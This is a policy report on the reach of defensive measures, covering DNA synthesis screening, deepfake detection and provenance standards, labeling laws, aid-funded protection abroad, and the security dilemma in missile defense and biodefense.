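Privacy is a concern because a company's DNA orders can reveal what it is developing. A free system called SecureDNA tries to solve this by scrambling the order before it leaves the supplier. Its servers compare the scrambled pieces with a scrambled list of dangerous sequences, so they never receive the unscrambled order. Screening takes less time than loading most web pages, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. This protects the sequence but not the customer's identity, which the supplier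 still has to check and, under NSTM-6, keep on record for years. Legislators could limit who may see those records and for what purpose.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises a more basic objection, that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier. IFP agrees that live pathogens need protection about as much as synthetic DNA does. But Sentinel Bio and its partners compared more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A supplier can see from a DNA order exactly what the buyer wants to make, but can learn almost nothing about a buyer's plans from an order for pipettes.

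Gronvall also supports screening, but as one measure among many, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Sentinel Bio is starting a separate program for other routes, including live pathogens and laboratories that run experiments for hire.

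## Can deepfakes be detected alone, or does media need a shared standard?

Suppose a hospital's finance office receives a video message from the director asking for an urgent payment. The video might be a *deepfake*, an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered to look genuine. The office can run a *detector*, software that estimates from a file's content whether AI made it. Or it can look for *provenance*, a verifiable record of the video's origin and edits.

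Any hospital, bank or newsroom can start using a detector today, but detectors have trouble keeping up with new AI video. Provenance records depend more on cooperation because they need high coverage. The camera or AI tool has to write the record, editing software and platforms have to keep it, and someone has to read it.

### How a detector learns

Developers train a detector on thousands of files labeled real or fake, adjusting the software until it gives the fakes higher scores. The developers don't specify which features to use, so the detector learns whatever separates the two groups, such as a blurred edge where a program pasted one face over another. A new generator may not leave that edge, and the detector then has little evidence that the file is fake.

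The detector may also have learned something irrelevant, for instance that the fakes in its training set were slightly darker. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to shortcuts like this.

Compression also makes detection harder, because platforms shrink uploaded files, which can wipe out faint traces of AI. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) calls detection "nearly worthless in the real world" if slight damage to an image disrupts it. The contest drew 337 participants, who had 24 hours to run their detectors on images with unknown kinds of damage. The best entries combined several large models and trained them on deliberately damaged images.

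An attacker can also evade detection by deliberately lowering a fake's quality. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that simple reductions in quality defeated most open-source detectors in one test by the identity-checking company Sumsub. A more skilled attacker can calculate tiny changes that push a detector's score toward "real". *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes this weakness even in detectors that otherwise perform well.

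### Tests on recent fakes

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector gets 100%, and guessing gets 50%.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), the best-known test on real-world material, uses 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people shared on social media or sent to a detection service in 2024. The material comes from 88 websites and covers 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older tests, a drop large enough to bring even a nearly perfect detector to about the level of guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, and they were still less accurate than forensic analysts.

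Video generators have improved much since 2024. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of one person speaking and made 2,420 fake ones with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They tested nine detectors, all trained on an older set of face-swap videos, and asked people to judge the clips. The table compares the results with those for CelebDF++, a set of older kinds of fakes.

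| | CelebDF++ | DF26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best detector on DF26 (AUC) | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| Best detector on CelebDF++ (AUC) | 94.3% | 49.8% |
| Fake videos that people judged correctly | 74.5% | 52.6% |
| Real videos that people judged correctly | 75.5% | 76.0% |

The detector that did best on the older fakes did no better than guessing on the new ones. People did badly too. One generator started from a frame of real video, and people labeled its clips "fake" only 25% of the time, about as often as they did real videos (24%). Three of the detectors did fairly well on the same clips, with AUCs of about 80% to 84%, so software can sometimes use traces that people can't see.

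The test put people at a disadvantage in some ways. The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, and the viewers, mostly students at technical universities, presumably didn't know the speakers. A finance clerk who has worked with the director for years may notice an odd phrase or a wrong name.

Outdated training explains much of the failure, but developers can't easily tell in advance which new clips will help. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from just one of the generators. Its AUC rose to at least 93% on three commercial generators whose clips it had never seen, though its average across all the generators rose only from 76% to 82%. Retraining it on a second generator's clips instead barely changed the average, and using a third generator's clips lowered it.

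A hospital that buys a detector needs a supplier who keeps retraining it. That supplier may depend on the companies that make the generators. The researchers can use their commercial clips only for testing, because the terms of the service they got them through forbid training other software on them.

### One detector, two very different jobs

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real files, a much better result than any detector achieved on DF26. A platform uses it to scan 100,000 uploads, of which 1% are fake. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 fakes and 4,950 of the 99,000 real files, so only 900 of the 5,850 flagged files, or about 15%, are fake.

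If *f* is the share of files that are fake, the share of flagged files that are fake is

0.9*f* ÷ (0.9*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*))

The result depends heavily on *f*, which statisticians call the *base rate*.

| Share of files that are fake | Share of flagged files that are fake |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 95% |

The same detector works much better for a bank that checks only a few suspicious calls, such as those in which a customer wants to send a large sum to a new account. If 30% of these calls are fake, 89% of the bank's alarms are correct. A false alarm also takes little work to resolve, since a clerk only has to call the customer back. The platform, by contrast, would have to review 4,950 false alarms or else penalize thousands of honest users. For even half of the platform's alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than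 1% of real files.

These odds are much worse with a realistic detector. The best detector on DF26 misses 36% of fakes and wrongly flags 36% of real videos when it is set to make both errors at the same rate. At those rates, fewer than 2% of the platform's alarms and about 43% of the bank's would be correct.

The bank also can't treat a call as safe just because the detector passed it. Even with the better detector, about 4% of the suspicious calls it passes are fake. The hospital's finance office can take the simpler precaution of calling the director on a number it already has, which works no matter how convincing the fake is.

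Platforms have started to act on what their software detects. On December 2, 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI posts that their creators haven't labeled, and acknowledged that its systems will sometimes be wrong (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Facebook adopted the same rule and will also restrict accounts that repeatedly fail to label such posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Creators can ask for a review on both platforms. A mild penalty with a right of appeal suits a system that probably flags many posts wrongly, but it does little to stop a fraudster who can open a new account. X was testing automatic AI labels in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

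The base rate also matters for statistics about fakes. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October the detection company Resemble AI examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged one file in 11 as containing AI media. A detector with the error rates in the example would flag one file in 20 even if no ad used AI, and one in 11 if only about 5% did. Resemble's detector may be far more accurate. But false alarms are unlikely to explain why only 2 of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed AI use.

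### How a signed record works

Provenance relies on records of where media came from instead of guesses based on its content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organizations and AI companies. Its records are known publicly as *Content Credentials*.

The process starts when somebody takes a photo. The camera calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered the photo. It then writes a *manifest*, which contains the hash and facts such as the camera model and the time, and signs it with a secret key. A certificate, like the ones that identify websites, shows whose key it is.

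If the photographer then brightens the photo in Photoshop, the old hash no longer matches. So Photoshop writes a second manifest, which contains a new hash, describes the edit and refers to the camera's manifest, and signs it with its own key. Each further edit in software that follows the standard adds another entry to the history.

To verify the photo, a newspaper's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the latest manifest. It also checks the signatures and whether the signers are on a trusted list. If someone has changed the photo outside this chain, the hashes won't match. AI generators can also write manifests. A clip that The Washington Post made with OpenAI's video tool Sora carried the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI."

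A valid record doesn't show that a picture is true. Somebody can photograph a screen playing a deepfake, and the camera will correctly sign the photo. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that the standard also guarantees less than its promoters have suggested. Software that checks a file will detect tampering with the credentials, but the standard lets some parts of the file fall into an "exclusion range", where changes can go unnoticed.

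The bigger weakness is that records are easy to lose, since a screenshot creates a new file without one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a record, called a manifest, as evidence when present and "silent when absent." Most real photos also lack a record, so a missing one is almost no help in telling whether a picture is fake.

### Marks inside the picture

An invisible *watermark* is harder to lose than a signed record because it is part of the picture. The generator makes changes throughout the image that are too faint for people to see but that the right software can detect. Google's SynthID does this for images and other media. A watermark can survive a screenshot that removes the signed record. It can also point to a stored copy of that record, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests, so that a viewer can recover the image's history.

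Watermarks have their own weaknesses. Editing a picture with another AI model redraws parts of it and may erase the watermark. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends such editing as a stress test for any watermark. People who run an open-weight generator on their own computers can often switch the watermark off. Watermarks also don't help viewers who can't check for them. In October 2025 neither Google nor OpenAI offered the public a detector for the hidden marks in their videos, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

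### Who writes the records and who loses them

In October 2023, Leica began selling the first consumer camera that signs its photos. Sony, Nikon and Canon have since added the feature to professional models, according to *Dream machine* (2026). Google built it into the Pixel 10 phone in August 2025, says the marketing company Make Influence, and Adobe supports it in Photoshop. OpenAI and Google attach C2PA records to the output of their AI tools. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

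When The Washington Post posted a Sora clip on eight platforms in October 2025, all eight removed the clip's provenance record. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was synthetic, in a description they had to open.

A larger test in March 2026 had mixed results. A reporter at Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content.

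| Platform | Share of AI posts that it labeled |
| --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% of images |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit the previous October. The posts were also the easiest possible cases, because they came from well-known tools and nobody had tried to hide their origin.

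Many of the failures came from companies writing and reading different formats. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that OpenAI and Google put their AI notice in a C2PA manifest, while Meta puts it in an older kind of photo metadata. LinkedIn reads the manifest, so it labeled everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, even though Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee. Instagram reads the older metadata. Pinterest reads both formats but can't interpret Google's more complex manifests.

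None of these companies needed a treaty, and nearly all had publicly promised to label AI content, but they still failed to coordinate. IPTC recommends that every AI company write its notice in both formats, which each could do without waiting for the others.

A newsroom can verify its own photos without relying on the platforms. It can give its photographers cameras that sign their photos, then check each record when the file arrives, before anyone uploads it. This doesn't help with a stranger's video of an explosion, which is often the footage editors most need to check.

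### What the law requires

Governments are making labeling compulsory because voluntary labeling has worked poorly. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can read. People and organizations that use AI professionally to make deepfakes must also tell the audience that AI made or altered the content, with lighter rules for art and satire. The duties apply to companies that serve the European market, wherever they are based, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

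California's AI Transparency Act requires a hidden notice that gives the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The company must also offer a free tool for checking files. The legislature rewrote the law on September 30, 2026 with SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The bill extended the law from generators with more than a million monthly users to any that the public can use in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. A violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

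| Date | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2, 2026 | Marking and labeling duties begin | Duties begin for large AI companies |
| September 30, 2026 | | SB 1000 covers smaller ones too |
| December 2, 2026 | Generators already on the market before August must comply | |
| January 1, 2027 | | Duties begin for large platforms and for sites that host AI models |
| February 2, 2027 | Companies' watermark detectors must work together | |
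| January 1, 2028 | | Duties begin for makers of cameras and phones |

California's platform rules may matter most, because most provenance records disappear on platforms. The rules will require large platforms to look for provenance data in users' posts and make it available to viewers. After the European deadline in February, a journalist should be able to check a file once instead of trying each company's detector in turn.

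A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet the European rules. The law firm Paul, Weiss says signatories must normally use at least two kinds of marking, such as a signed record and an invisible watermark, and offer a way to detect the marks, usually for free. Detecting fakes that carry no mark is optional for now, because the available tools aren't reliable enough to meet the Act's requirements.

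According to the European Commission, 266 organizations had signed the code by November 18, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But of the six companies behind the seven generators in DF26, only Google had signed. The other five still have to obey the law if they offer their generators in Europe, and will have to show regulators that their own methods are good enough.

### Will the people who matter label their fakes?

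One objection to a shared standard is that people who want to deceive others won't label their fakes. This year, scammers have used fake videos of the Governor of the Bank of Italy to promote investments. A scammer can pick a generator that adds no mark, just as a malicious buyer of DNA can pick a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Three of the seven generators in DF26 are free to download, and one of these made the clips that people found hardest to recognize as fake.

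The objection is right about determined attackers, and labeling laws won't protect the hospital from them. But many misleading pictures come from people who use whichever tool is easiest and lose track of where the picture came from, or who never meant to fool anyone, and marks can identify these pictures. Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, who study such labels, found that the labels do inform people that content is fake.

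Honest people also have a reason to sign real media, because liars can't easily copy a signature. When a hospital signs its public announcements, journalists can check them, and a forger can't produce the same signature without the hospital's key. Signing works without forgers' cooperation, but it does depend on people checking the signatures.

### Doubt about real recordings

Bandara worries about a future in which people distrust every photo and video "until it can be positively authenticated as being real." How reasonable that distrust would be depends on how many real files carry a record of their origin.

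Suppose again that 1% of files are fake, and that fakes never carry a valid camera signature. If 10% of real files are signed, about 1.1% of the unsigned ones are fake, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of a fake. If 95% of real files are signed, about 17% of the unsigned ones are fake, so suspicion is more reasonable, but most unsigned files are still genuine. The people who made them may have old phones, or may have removed the signature because it could identify them to a violent government. A platform that treated unsigned files as fake would silence many of these people.

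Patchy labeling of AI content could mislead viewers, because people who are used to seeing AI labels may assume that a post without one is real. In Indicator's test, 86% of the AI images posted to Instagram had no label.

Public awareness of deepfakes also helps liars, who can dismiss real recordings as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the *liar's dividend*. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers suggested in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument.

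Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly not when it was a video. However, the experiments took place before today's video generators existed, and people probably trust video less now. Viewers in the DF26 study called 24% of real clips fake, though they knew that some of the clips they saw would be fake.

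Detectors can help liars dismiss real videos as fake. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of real videos, and the detectors make their mistakes independently, a politician who runs a real but damaging video through 14 of them has about an even chance that at least one will flag it as fake. He can then publish that result and ignore the others. A camera's signature is harder to exploit this way, because everyone who checks the same file against the same list of trusted signers should get the same answer.

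## Can one party extend its defenses abroad without a treaty?

Europe's labeling rules for AI-generated media apply to any company that offers a generator there, even if its developers work in China or California, and neither government had to agree. A country can also change what people do abroad by giving them defensive tools or paying for their protection. These methods don't require a deal with a rival government, but someone abroad still has to cooperate, such as a DNA supplier that wants American customers or a health ministry that wants a laboratory.

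### Rules that spread through trade

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the European Union's rules spread without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two versions of its business. It then has a reason to ask its own government for the same rules, so that its local competitors face the same costs. The paper distinguishes this process from coercion through sanctions, because the rules spread through the market.

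A government can't always extend its rules abroad by regulating its own market. The market has to be too valuable for companies to give up, and the government needs the will to set strict rules and the staff to enforce them. The rules also have to apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, rather than to investors, who can move their money elsewhere. Finally, companies must find it impractical to keep separate standards for separate markets.

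Ishan Mehta and Hopkins argue that American purchasing rules could spread DNA screening in a similar way. The United States buys about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to screen too. Mehta and Hopkins think the rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Suppliers would also prefer one certificate that every country accepts, which would encourage them to follow the existing international standard. They also suggest trade agreements in which countries recognize each other's certificates, but countries would have to negotiate those.

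There is some evidence that the incentive works. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

The current American policy covers less of the market than Mehta and Hopkins' estimate, because it applies only to federally funded buyers. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, these buyers make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. If they buy as much on average as other customers, the policy directly covers about 23% to 30% of the world's purchases. Any further effect depends on suppliers choosing to screen their other orders too.

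Suppliers will probably check the DNA sequences in every order, because doing so costs little, but they could save money by checking customers only for orders tied to American grants. Bradford's condition about separate standards therefore holds better for sequence screening than for customer screening.

The condition about leaving is a bigger problem. Scientists with American grants can't easily escape the rules, but a malicious buyer can order from a supplier that has no interest in the American market.

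### Suppliers with no American customers

A company that sells only to laboratories in its own country loses nothing by ignoring American rules. Suppose that 60 of the world's 200 suppliers sell to Americans and together handle half of all orders. If all 60 start screening, half of all orders will be screened, but only 30% of suppliers will be screening them. If the software catches 90% of dangerous orders, a malicious buyer who picks a supplier at random has only a 27% chance of being stopped.

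The earlier American framework, from 2024, seems to have attracted few companies abroad. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* included 19 companies in August 2025. Fifteen were in the United States and the others in Taiwan, Germany, Austria and Britain, with none in mainland China. But the list doesn't claim to be complete, and by then the White House had ordered a replacement for the framework, so companies had little reason to sign up. The new policy is backed by official testing and may attract more of them.

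Some large Chinese suppliers screen orders even though China, like India, has no national screening policy. According to Mehta and Hopkins, BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the international consortium and have attested to following its standards.

Joining a consortium also doesn't guarantee good screening. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fictitious organization with no laboratory ordered DNA fragments from the 1918 flu virus. Thirty-six of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. If a purchasing rule accepts a supplier's word that it screens orders, suppliers can comply on paper without screening well.

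Pressure can also backfire. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) agrees with critics who call market-access conditions coercive, because the people affected have no vote on the rules and the rules may not suit local circumstances. A government that resents the pressure can impose conditions of its own or steer its laboratories toward domestic suppliers. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* says that the Brussels effect in technology depends partly on the lack of alternative global standards. A large rival can try to create such standards.

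A country also loses its leverage if it closes its market. Mehta and Hopkins report that some Americans called for tighter measures against Chinese suppliers after federal agents found an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas. If Congress banned those suppliers, they could no longer win American customers by screening, so they would have one less reason to do it.

### Giving the defense away

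When the maintainers of wolfSSL fixed a flaw that let attackers forge certificates, a hospital in Shanghai could install the new version on the same terms as one in Chicago, because open-source licenses don't let maintainers exclude users by country. Repairs made abroad also help protect the country that paid for the fix, since attackers often work through other people's machines. Volt Typhoon, for example, hid behind hijacked routers, and repairing routers abroad leaves fewer available to hijack.

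The gift has a price, because the donor's own spies can no longer use the flaw, and it helps only those who install it.

Giving away DNA screening tools is easier than getting people to use them. SecureDNA, the free system that checks DNA orders in scrambled form, comes from a Swiss foundation working with researchers in several countries, including some at Tsinghua University and the China National GeneBank. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, it covers pathogens and toxins on Chinese export-control lists as well as Western ones, and applies the rules of the region where the supplier operates. In a test on 67 million base pairs of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, it raised no random false alarms, and every gene it refused was closely related to a listed pathogen or toxin.

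The team estimated that a one-time payment of $50,000 would cover the central servers needed to screen all DNA made worldwide for five years. One donor could easily afford that. But a supplier can decline to use the system, and the team says such a refusal is "clearly something no software can prevent."

IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva, developed another free tool, the Common Mechanism, with experts from four continents. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler, 2024) presents it as a basic capability that could help more countries adopt screening. IBBIS based the tool in Switzerland so that it wouldn't seem to belong to any one national system. A supplier in China or India may accept it more readily than an American government tool.

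Even so, uptake of screening looks low. Zakaria and colleagues, some of whom work for IBBIS and SecureDNA, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers (about 10%) have screening that outsiders can identify. The true figure is probably higher, since some suppliers may screen without advertising it. The count also includes many more companies than IFP's 200 makers of gene-length DNA. Figures for the individual tools are harder to find. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025) gives one company, CATALOG, which stores data in DNA, as a case study for the Common Mechanism.

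Suppliers evidently face obstacles to screening besides cost. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers told IBBIS that the suppliers they used did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules. A supplier that installs a free tool in such a country may have no authority to call when it finds a suspicious order. Its competitors don't screen, and no customer or funder rewards it for screening. Zakaria and colleagues think that governments in many places haven't considered screening, though nobody there opposes it. If so, helping governments draft rules and set up a contact point may do more than offering another free program.

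Free testing helps suppliers that already want to screen. Every month NIST gives suppliers 1,000 sequences to label as dangerous or not, working through IBBIS, SecureDNA and the research organization MITRE. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that in July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75% of the dangerous ones, just above the pass mark of 95%. Suppliers that volunteer are probably better than average, so this result is weak evidence about the hundreds that don't.

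### Paying for someone else's protection

A free tool isn't enough for somebody who can't afford the staff to use it. In the earlier example of the hospital and clinic, an unprotected party expects to lose 20 through its own gap, and the clinic's carelessness costs the hospital another 30. If protection now costs the clinic 26, the clinic won't buy it, because it is worth only 20 to the clinic. But if the hospital, which is already protected, contributes slightly more than 6, the clinic has a reason to pay the rest, and the hospital avoids an expected loss of 30.

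The eradication of smallpox is the great success of this approach. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, recounts Edward Jenner's 1801 prediction that vaccination would wipe out the disease. Rich countries later eliminated it at home, but they had to keep vaccinating because a traveler could bring it back. They could stop only when every country was free of it, and some of the remaining infected countries needed help to get there.

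The final campaign against smallpox cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, according to the Center for Global Development. International donors provided $98 million in total, and the countries where smallpox was still spreading provided $200 million. Somalia had the last endemic case in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The United States saves the equivalent of its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

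*The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) estimates that the worldwide benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the cost. At that ratio, a country that received just 1% of the benefits could have paid for the whole campaign and still got back four times its money. Yet the campaign struggled to raise money, and Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* attributes this partly to free riding among the rich countries. A country may therefore wait for others to pay even when it would gain by paying alone.

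The campaign is weaker evidence that payment can replace agreement, because the World Health Organization (WHO) ran it with the consent of the countries involved, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War. Barrett calls it possibly the greatest achievement of international cooperation.

Smallpox donors could also stop paying once the disease was gone. Disease surveillance has no such end point, so it depends on the donor's politics every year. The Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network, which the WHO coordinates, has more than 700 laboratories that confirm suspected cases and track the strains in circulation. The United States was its only funder, at about $8 million a year. In March 2025, after the US government had frozen foreign aid and announced it would leave the WHO, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned that the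 network faced imminent shutdown. That spring the WHO surveyed 108 of its country offices about the wider cuts in aid, and about two-thirds reported disruption to disease surveillance.

The United States cut the money during a large measles outbreak in Texas, when it had an obvious interest in knowing where measles was spreading. Having several donors would make such a network harder to shut down, but they would have to agree on who pays what. Training local staff and leaving them with equipment they can afford to run would also help some of the protection outlast the funding.

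### Governments that refuse

All of these methods depend on people abroad being willing to cooperate, and a government may refuse even if it is not planning an attack. One that is hiding an outbreak can keep out foreign-funded laboratories, and one that distrusts a free screening tool can forbid its suppliers to use it.

A secret weapons program is even harder to influence, because a state laboratory that makes its own DNA doesn't order from suppliers or need American grants. A country's public cooperation, even when generous, is weak evidence that it has no such program. The Soviet Union donated huge amounts of vaccine to the smallpox campaign, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons program who moved to the United States, has said that it also developed smallpox as a weapon.

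Acting alone is therefore a fair substitute for agreement mainly when the people abroad are careless, short of money or unaware of the danger. It also helps if the donor can check the results without a foreign government's permission. For example, a country can test a DNA supplier by ordering from it. NIST placed 12 orders containing viral DNA, and suppliers filled three of them without follow-up, though some may have recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. Checking whether a state laboratory closed to outsiders has stopped its work would require inspectors, who would need that government's consent.

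Defenses also differ in how much coverage they need. Each repaired foreign router removes a little risk, so a software fix is worth giving away even if most people ignore it. DNA screening achieves much less until most suppliers take part. Purchasing rules and free tools may bring in companies that export to the United States, but a supplier with only local customers will probably start screening when its own government requires it.

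## Can a defensive step make a rival feel less safe?

A government can start collecting software flaws to repair them without a rival's consent, but the collection also gives it ways to break into other countries' computers. The rival can't see which flaws the government repairs and which it keeps, so it may start its own collection, and both countries could end up less safe.

Steps that make one state safer can make another feel less safe, a problem known as the *security dilemma*. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with ordinary life, where putting bars on your windows alarms only burglars. States often have no such harmless option. Britain once needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade. Other countries couldn't rely on Britain's good intentions, because a later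 government might have different ones.

### Four situations

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on whether offense or defense has the advantage and on whether rivals can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Combining these two factors gives four situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rivals can't tell the two apart** | Most dangerous: states race to arm and may strike first | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure |
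| **Rivals can tell the two apart** | Peaceful states can arm without alarming each other, but an aggressor may still succeed | Safest: defenses alarm nobody, and aggressors give themselves away |

Europe before the First World War came close to the most dangerous situation. Leaders thought that attackers had a big advantage, and they saw little difference between an army meant for conquest and one meant for protection. Trench warfare soon showed that they were wrong about the advantage. Jervis thinks that Europe would have been in the safest situation if its leaders had understood the technology they had. Wrongly believing that attackers have the advantage can therefore be as dangerous as a situation in which they do.

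He also suggests some rough tests for telling defense from offense. A purely defensive measure, such as a fort, can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. A weapon that depends on surprise is almost always offensive.

Software patching passes both tests. Patching a hospital computer doesn't enable it to attack other computers, and a rival can read the published fix. It is less clear whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching for flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later. Patching therefore starts at the lower left of the table and could move to the lower right if defenders find most of the flaws and users install the fixes.

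Biosurveillance also belongs at the lower left. Testing a city's sewage can't infect anyone abroad, but attackers probably have the advantage in biology, so a country with excellent testing still has a lot to fear.

Secret vulnerability research belongs at the upper left, at least for now. An exploit can be used across borders, and it works best against someone who doesn't know about the flaw. Outsiders can't tell whether a team is looking for flaws to repair them or to use them. Missile defense also belongs in the top row, although it sounds like the most defensive of the four.

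### How a shield can look like preparation for an attack

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each deterred a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat was credible only if enough missiles would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. Jervis writes that in this context "offensive weapons are those that provide defense," because a country that could protect its cities from retaliation could attack without being destroyed in return.

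An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a country has 400 nuclear warheads, and its rival has a shield that can stop 40. If the country launches all of them, 360 get through, so the shield hardly matters. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 90% of the warheads on the ground, only 40 remain, and the shield can stop them all. The shield is far more useful to the rival if it attacks first than if it waits.

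The threatened country can respond by building more warheads or hiding them on submarines. It can also plan to launch as soon as its radar shows an attack, which is cheaper but could start a war by mistake.

Jervis counts secure retaliation on both sides as an advantage for defense, because neither side gains by attacking. A standoff between land-based missiles therefore belongs at the upper right of the table, since the missiles can be used either to retaliate or to strike first. A good shield, combined with missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles, would move the standoff to the upper left.

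The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was an attempt to prevent this. It limited each country to two defended areas, and a 1974 protocol reduced that to one, with at most 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but shut the site down in 1976 after a few months. Some supporters of arms control objected to defending cities but not to defending missile fields, because protecting missiles makes retaliation more certain.

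In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect the following June. He wanted defenses against a small attack by terrorists or a country such as North Korea. The system that followed has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a full Russian attack.

President Vladimir Putin at first called the American withdrawal a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia's security. The day after it took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons designed to get past missile defenses, including a maneuvering hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as a response to the withdrawal. He may have wanted them anyway, but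 the withdrawal gave him a convenient justification.

China had more reason to worry because it had far fewer warheads, and a small shield matters more to a country with a small arsenal. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. China doesn't explain its buildup, and missile defense is probably only one of several reasons for it.

American plans now go much further. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against attacks by major powers as well as smaller ones, with interceptors in orbit. The official price of the project, since named Golden Dome, was $175 billion that May. China and Russia jointly called it deeply destabilizing. Trump also ordered work on ways to defeat missiles before launch, which a rival would find very hard to tell from a first strike.

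AI could make a missile shield more effective. Software would have to combine data from many satellites and radars, tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors within minutes. Similar software could search satellite images for mobile missile launchers, which would make it easier to destroy most of a rival's warheads on the ground. A rival can count interceptors but can't see how good the software is, so it may plan as if it works well.

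### Protective research on germs

Jervis notes that a navy has to study how an enemy might find its submarines to know whether they are safe. The results also help it hunt the enemy's submarines. Biodefense has the same problem, because researchers who want to protect people from a biological weapon may need to know what the weapon could do.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of biological weapons but allows work with pathogens for protective purposes. The two often differ in intent, which the convention has no inspectors to examine. The United States had ended its offensive program in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its own program. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of that program, has written that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were doing the same. He changed his mind only in 1991, when he toured former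 American weapons sites and found no program.

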